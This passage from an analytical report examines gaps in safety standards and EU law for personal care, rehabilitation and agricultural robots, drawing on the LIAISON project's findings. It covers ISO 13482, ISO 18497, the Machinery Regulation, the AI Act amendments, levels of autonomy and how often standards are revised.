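Both developers and standards writers provided evidence of this gap. Participants in LIAISON's workshop at the European Robotics Forum generally thought it essential that ISO 13482 consider older people, children and pregnant women. They named differences that designers would need to know about, including body size, reaction time, understanding of the situation, physical disabilities and safe limit values for each group. They also warned against treating any of these groups as uniform, and wanted training to take different users into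 account.

A force that only bruises a factory worker could break the wrist of a frail 85-year-old. A small child's head may be at the height where a robot arm passes an adult's hip. A robot that meets limits taken from research on healthy adults can therefore still be dangerous in a family home.

The representative of ISO's working group on service robot safety agreed that the standard needed more guidance for specific types of user. The group intended to revise the definition of personal care robots with these users in mind. Drukarch and colleagues report that "the 2020 revised standard" made no such change, but no new edition came out in 2020. ISO counts the 2014 text as the first edition and the revision now awaiting approval as the second. Drukarch and colleagues may have meant an internal draft or a routine review.

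The 2024 draft contains at least one precaution. It requires manufacturers to consider whether the numbers in two of the standards it refers to, on the placing of safeguards and on ergonomic design, suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This note warns developers that a number may be wrong, but it doesn't supply a better one or mention pregnant women. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, also recognises that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

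### A second opinion on ISO 13482

Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard examined the same standard, ISO 13482, in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021). They argued that it did too little to protect pedestrians and bystanders because it treated public places as if they had the same hazards as homes and offices. In a street or a station, a robot has to move among crowds and respect social rules about distance, and people may block or provoke it. They called for changes to the standard or a new one.

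This supports LIAISON's general view that the standard assumed too narrow a range of people and situations. The article does not confirm the particular gaps at the medical boundary or in the GDPR, which it does not cover. The LIAISON team also cites the article as a source for its desk research, so it is only a partly independent check.

### Rehabilitation robots under two sets of law

A robot that moves a patient's leg in therapy is a medical device, and usually also a machine with motors and moving parts. Its manufacturer must therefore consider both medical device law and machinery law. LIAISON's 2021 policy brief and 2023 paper both warn developers about this, but the brief cites Article 1.3 of the MDR for the rule and the paper cites Article 1.6.

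The MDR's rule on machinery is in Article 1(12), not in Article 1(3), which covers mixed purposes, or Article 1(6), which lists products outside the MDR. Article 1(12) requires a device that is also machinery to meet the Machinery Directive's essential health and safety requirements, but only where a relevant hazard exists and to the extent that those requirements are more specific than the MDR's own. When the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive, the reference will be to the Regulation instead.

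These two conditions mean that the maker of the leg robot does not have to satisfy both laws in full. For each machinery hazard, such as a hand getting trapped in a joint, it has to check whether machinery law is more detailed. That still takes someone who knows both fields, and Drukarch and colleagues point out that learning the rules and validating safety is a burden for start-ups and small firms.

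The project's findings on rehabilitation robots come mostly from published literature, mainly *Safety assessment of rehabilitation robots* (2021), a review by Bessler, Prange-Lasonder, Schaake and colleagues. Several of them worked on COVR, including its coordinator, Aske Bach Lassen.

### Too few harmonised standards

The European Commission (2021) explains that harmonised standards work under Article 8(1) of the MDR much as they do in machinery law. But when the MDR began to apply in May 2021, the existing medical standards were harmonised under the old Medical Device Directive. Bessler and colleagues expected manufacturers to have few or no harmonised standards for the MDR until about May 2024.

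Without a harmonised standard, a manufacturer can still follow IEC 80601-2-78 and use the results as evidence. But it has to argue that the results satisfy the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and a notified body may disagree.

The European Commission later acknowledged the shortage of harmonised standards, describing it in a document in its register of expert groups as one of the most significant problems in carrying out the MDR. It attributed the delay partly to its own long publication procedures and partly to a lack of resources and available experts at the European standards bodies. LIAISON had hoped that better information from developers would improve standards, but such information is of little use to a committee without people to process it.

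RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard* reported in 2026 that the Commission had since adopted further harmonised standards for medical devices and diagnostics. IEC 80601-2-78 was not harmonised in 2021, and it is less clear whether it is now. The European version, EN IEC 80601-2-78, appears in a European Commission list of medical standards, but that does not prove that the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. Anyone who wants to rely on the standard would need to check the Journal first.

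### How to show that a safety function works

Suppose a rehabilitation exoskeleton has a function that cuts the motor's power before the knee joint receives too much torque. The manufacturer has to validate this function, which means producing evidence that it meets its target under defined conditions. An engineer might strap the device to an artificial leg with sensors, provoke a fault, and record the highest torque and the time until the motor stops.

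The test result depends on many details, including how stiff the artificial leg is, which positions the engineer tests it in, and how many times they repeat the test. Bessler and colleagues found that standards gave no guidance on how to carry out validation measurements, and that the information developers needed was rare or scattered across several documents.

COVR wrote its test protocols to fill this gap. Most participants in LIAISON's workshop called protocols a very clear and valuable tool for validation, though the project does not say how many. It also did not compare developers who used a protocol with those who did not.

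The gap was narrower for personal care robots. An ISO companion document to ISO 13482 describes test methods, some for all personal care robots and some only for certain types, such as wearable ones. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment. A rehabilitation developer can use these methods but has to justify using them on patients, who may have stiff joints or little feeling in their legs.

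By November 2024, the standards catalogue Genorma listed a published ISO standard with test methods for walking exoskeletons in the medical category that IEC 80601-2-78 covers. Engineers still need medical data to determine how much torque a particular patient's knee can bear, because they cannot learn this from a test method.

CWA 17835:2022, the workshop agreement to which Fosch-Villaronga contributed, covers safety testing for human-robot collaboration in general. Members of ROSSINI, another European project on collaborative robots, worked on it with COVR. EFFRA, an association for manufacturing research, describes it as a possible reference for future standards. The LIAISON page does not attribute any particular passage to the project. A manufacturer that follows the agreement gets a test method but no presumption of conformity.

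## Gaps in the rules for farm robots and for robots used across sectors

### Small robots and ISO 18497

ISO 18497:2018, the third standard LIAISON examined, set design principles for highly automated farm machines working in fields. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch object that it covered large autonomous machines and left out small robots, which were already on the market. Oz, for example, a weeding robot from the French company Naïo Technologies, is one metre long and 45 centimetres wide.

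The scope of the 2018 standard does not mention size. According to CEN's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2019), the European edition covers highly automated machines and vehicles, such as tractors, implements and self-propelled machinery, "during agricultural field operations". ISO (2018) excluded forestry, farmyard and barn work, and public roads. Oz could therefore fall within the standard when weeding a field, though a developer who read the examples might well have concluded that the standard was about tractors.

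People at LIAISON's workshop also disagreed about whether robots fit the standard's definition of a highly automated agricultural machine. The standards lead of DIH-AgROBOfood, the farm robot network, told the team that no safety standard addressed agricultural robots. That was too strong, since agROBOfood's *Standardization needs analysis and potential contributions* has a section on ISO 18497:2018. But a standard's scope is unclear if people who work with these robots disagree about what it covers.

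The exclusions also caused problems. agROBOfood's *Strawberry harvesting and tending robots* describes a robot arm on a mobile base that picks fruit inside a plastic tunnel, then drives across the farm to the next one. Picking seems to be a field operation, but the 2018 text may not have covered the trip across the farmyard.

ISO replaced the standard in July 2024 with four documents, on design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. The first, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), still excludes forestry and public roads but no longer excludes farmyards and barns, and it has no size limit. These changes close most of the gap in scope. However, the document is a type B standard, and its introduction states that more specific type C standards are still necessary.

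The proposed ISO 26604-1 would cover autonomous machines that work the soil in fields, orchards, vineyards and greenhouses. ISO closed the vote on the proposal on 4 May 2026. The standard would apply to mechanical weeding robots like Oz, but not to spraying or strawberry-picking robots.

### Starting up near people

The policy brief finds that automatic start-up conflicts with the Machinery Directive, under which a machine must not make unexpected movements near a person. But the Directive does let a machine in automatic mode start without anyone pressing a button, provided that this does not create a hazardous situation. ISO's 2018 standard, *Agricultural machinery and tractors*, also had clauses on automated engine start and the related hazard checks.

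The harder, technical problem is for the robot to establish that nobody is close by, including behind whatever it is towing. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) compares test methods from Japan and France. The Japanese protocol for tractors includes an optional test for this, in which testers place an obstacle in the hazard zone, the area where the machine could injure someone, and check that the tractor detects it and stays still.

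The 2024 standard has its own section on start-up. Developers still have to show in their risk assessment that an automatic start is safe.

### An operator who is somewhere else

The Machinery Directive's rules for mobile machines are written for machines with a driver who rides on them, walks beside them or steers them by remote control. But a farmer may be at home while a robot works, and still be legally responsible for its safe operation and need to be able to put it into a safe state at any time.

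The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Piovaccari and colleagues still give the original date of 14 January, which has been corrected. They describe the regulation as the first EU law to include "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that ensure all essential safety functions in their travel and working area without constant interaction from an operator. A human supervisor may watch from a distance, but can start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position only with a view of the working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off, so a robot on a farm with poor mobile coverage could keep stopping.

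Liability law, not the Regulation, determines who pays if the robot injures a walker. The Regulation also leaves most questions about tractors to a separate law, Regulation (EU) 167/2013, which Piovaccari and colleagues say does not address autonomous vehicles. A driverless tractor and a weeding robot in the same field can therefore fall under different laws.

### Sensors in fog and rain

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch found no requirements in ISO 18497:2018 for detection systems in harsh weather, and suggested referring to norms that the World Meteorological Organization was preparing. They cite no respondent for this, and the 2023 paper leaves it out. Still, fog scatters a laser scanner's light and mud can cover a camera, so a robot may miss a person it would have stopped for in clear conditions.

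The second part of the 2024 standard has a clause on the operational limits of perception systems. ISO also added annexes on sensor technologies and detection performance, but these are only informative, so manufacturers do not have to follow them.

French robot makers and the research institute INRAE went further in a project called ARPA. Engineers put the robot in a chamber with artificial fog and rain and test it first with nothing in front of it, then with a standard obstacle at the edges of the hazard zone and the larger warning zone around it. Another test uses a heated dummy of a child, standing or lying down. The Japanese protocol uses the standard obstacle, which represents a seated person, for both people and objects.

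The German commission KAN, in which employers, employees, the state and accident insurers agree positions on standards, wants tests closer to the French ones. In *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), it calls for dummies of adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, lying and kneeling, and says today's assistance systems do not detect people safely enough. KAN also reports in *Driverless* that safety representatives still find the new international documents unsatisfactory. Piovaccari and colleagues add that there is no internationally recognised certification process, so a robot can pass a fog test in France without the result being recognised elsewhere.

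### How developers coped

Developers without a suitable standard used harmonised standards from other sectors and argued by analogy. For anything those standards did not cover, they documented their own risk analysis, described their safeguards, and showed how well these worked.

Suppose a company fits a weeding robot with a bumper that stops the motors on contact, and applies a standard for driverless warehouse trucks, which assumes a flat, dry floor. The company has to work out how much further the robot slides on wet soil, and whether the bumper reacts to a person's leg but not to every plant. If its reasoning is sound, the robot may be as safe as one covered by its own standard. But the warehouse standard gives no presumption of conformity for a field robot, and another company may unknowingly repeat the same work.

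The French industry association RobAgri offered a partial remedy through its SolRob project, which developed a common method of risk analysis. RobAgri shared the method with all its members. This resembles the short loop in Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg's model, which runs from developer to developer without a regulator.

In their policy brief, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch say they learned from interacting with the agricultural community that the rules are ill-suited to farm robots. Their passages on unexpected movement, absent operators and borrowed standards match Naïo Technologies' *Normalisation of agricultural robots* almost word for word. The trade publication Future Farming ran that text as *Harmonising standards for agricultural robots* in 2019, a year before LIAISON began, but the policy brief does not list it among its references. These three findings seem to come mainly from one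 manufacturer, although its safety head, Cédric Seguineau, also coordinated a safety group at the European farm machinery association CEMA and so probably knew of other companies' problems too. Naïo's text calls the regulatory context "at times ill-suited and inaccurate", while the policy brief omits "at times".

### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to check a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" before sale if the system performs a safety function. A robot that uses such a system to recognise people would need this check, but not one that uses machine learning only to tell carrots from weeds and detects people with a conventional scanner.

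The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must be able to show to authorities for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a system that learned only before sale and no longer changes. The proposed ISO 26604-1 excludes self-evolving behaviour, so it would not help developers of such robots where the law is most demanding.

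The AI Act was supposed to add more requirements. Its 2024 version classed AI that served as a safety component as high-risk if the product needed a third-party check, and gave the AI's maker duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight, among others. The EU changed this in 2026. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported a deal on looser duties for industry in May. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval in June.

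Ståhl and Romani (2026), both trade union officials, explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the amendments take machinery out of the high-risk rules that apply directly. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

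Their worry is partly justified. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty could help investigators in the forklift case if the brake counts as self-evolving, but the data is for national authorities, and the Regulation gives the driver no right to see it. The Regulation also has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed requirements on training data. But a small robot maker now has one main safety law to follow instead of two. The change concerns machinery, so it does not settle the position of rehabilitation robots that are medical devices.

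### When a robot changes sector

Safety standards for collaborative robots are written for particular fields, and LIAISON's publications warn that their requirements can conflict. Such a conflict would affect an exoskeleton meant for both warehouses and clinics. The warning comes from the review by Bessler and colleagues, and Drukarch and colleagues repeat it without quoting two clauses that contradict each other. It is therefore hard to judge how often developers face a direct conflict and how often they do not know which standard applies.

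A conflict might arise if the strawberry robot's arm were a cobot from a factory. Standards for industrial cobots allow contact between arm and worker as long as force and pressure stay below set limits, while the 2024 farm standard focuses on detecting obstacles and avoiding harmful contact. The two can be reconciled because, according to the final draft by ISO (2024), some machines may touch a person if the contact causes no harm. But the developer still has to choose the limits, and the factory figures assume adult workers, while a farm that sells its own fruit may have children walking about.

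The 2025 edition of ISO's industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, incorporates the earlier technical specification on cobots, ISO/TS 15066, and treats collaboration as a feature of the application rather than of the robot. This is a sensible change, because an arm that is safe next to a person when it moves a foam block may be unsafe when it holds a knife. NSAI (2025), the Irish standards body, similarly describes collaboration as turning the robot's restricted workspace into a shared one.

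The new edition brings together most of the requirements for factory cobots, but it is of little help for cobots used elsewhere because it is still a standard for industrial environments. Standards bodies also still divide the field by robot type and setting. For example, DIN's *Robotics* lists a project, begun in March 2026, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, such as legged ones.

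### Levels of autonomy

Car makers have a common scale of automation from SAE, an engineering association, with six levels. LIAISON's publications note that personal care, rehabilitation and farm robots have no such scale, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for what. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed one for medical robots in 2017:

- **Level 0, no autonomy:** The robot follows the user's commands, as a remote-controlled surgical arm does.
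- **Level 1, robot assistance:** A person stays in continuous control and the robot guides or steadies the movement.
- **Level 2, task autonomy:** A person starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out under supervision.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy:** The robot proposes strategies and a person selects or approves one.
- **Level 4, high autonomy:** The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
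- **Level 5, full autonomy:** The robot performs a whole procedure without a person.

Drukarch and colleagues welcome the scale but want more detail on how it applies to particular kinds of medical robot. The scale fits other fields poorly, since a weeding robot makes no medical decisions and has no doctor to supervise it. A single level also can't describe a machine whose functions differ in autonomy. For example, a farm robot may steer by itself all day but need a person to lower the hoe.

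ISO "deliberately" rejected the car scale for farm machines because the machines and their functions vary too much. Its 2024 standard instead describes combinations of functions and modes. For example, a function is semi-autonomous if the machine performs it alone for part of the working cycle and an operator controls it for the rest. ISO adds that these terms are not levels or categories of machine. This approach suits safety engineering better because a designer needs to know what happens when a particular function fails. A common scale would still help buyers compare products and help courts decide how closely someone should have been watching the machine.

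### Is safety more than avoiding injury?

Participants in LIAISON's workshop thought standards should go beyond physical safety and cover privacy, liability, ethics, the environment and psychological effects. The policy brief supports this with a 2021 article by Alberto Martinetti, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, which divides safety into five dimensions. The argument is that robots now talk to people, connect to cloud services and change through learning, so they can do harm without hitting anyone.

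The table below is an assessment of how far a technical standard could deal with each dimension. The examples are not from the article.

| Dimension | What a standard can measure | What other law has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction, physical and social | Contact force, speed, distance, clarity of signals | Whether a robot may mislead a user about what it is |
| Psychosocial | Stress at different speeds and distances, though imprecisely | Workload, isolation and surveillance at work |
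| Cybersecurity | Access controls, update procedures, resistance to known attacks | Duties to report attacks, and penalties |
| Temporal | Tests after updates, logs of software versions | Who is liable when a robot changes after sale |
| Societal | Energy use or noise of one machine | Job losses, access to care, effects on small farms |

Cybersecurity fits most easily, because an attacker who disables a scanner creates a physical danger and engineers can test for known weaknesses. The Machinery Regulation requires protection against corruption, so that a connected device or an attack cannot make the machine dangerous. Voting on CEN's draft cybersecurity standard for farm and earth-moving machines, *Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery* (2025), closed in March 2026.

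Psychological stress is harder to cover in a standard. The Machinery Directive already required manufacturers to reduce it for operators, and the Machinery Regulation extends this requirement to stress from interacting with a machine in a shared space. A standard could limit how fast an arm approaches someone's face, but a numerical limit on loneliness in a care home would be meaningless because the home's staffing matters more than the robot's design.

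Societal effects depend on how many robots people buy and what they use them for, so testing one robot reveals little about these effects. Another reason to keep them out of standards is that industry has the most influence on standards committees, as Fosch Villaronga and Golia point out. If these committees decided what counts as a fair effect on jobs or privacy, companies would be making choices that belong to legislatures. The five dimensions are more useful as a checklist for developers and lawmakers than as an outline for a standard.

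The farm network told LIAISON that its community was not yet ready for ethical and social questions, because farm robots barely interact with people. But according to KAN's position, the danger zones around such machines are generally open to the public, which is a reason to doubt that interaction is so limited.

### Five years between revisions

ISO reviews its standards every five years. Of the 15 people LIAISON asked, six thought this was too long and nine did not.

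Most of the reasons on record favour keeping the interval. Some fields have too few experts active in ISO to revise standards faster. Gathering enough experience takes time, and participants did not want revisions based on single cases. They also argued that a standard should be a reliable framework, which frequent changes would undermine. A small company that has just paid for tests would have particular reason to agree. Other participants said it depended on whether a field was settled or still young. This is the best argument for more frequent revision, because a robot maker in a young field may have to work for years with a standard that was not written with its product in mind.

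The publication dates suggest that the five-year review interval is not the main problem. ISO took five years and eight months to replace ISO 18497:2018, but 14 years to replace the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, and it still has not replaced the 2014 text of ISO 13482. A review only obliges a committee to consider whether a standard needs changing. The committee may then confirm it unchanged or spend years on a new edition. Shortening the interval to three years would give the same few experts more reviews to do.

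ISO can also publish a supplement while the main standard stays in force. It did this for cobots in 2016 with ISO/TS 15066, nine years before the contents became part of ISO 10218. The supplement gave cobot developers contact limits, and makers of ordinary industrial robots did not have to change anything.
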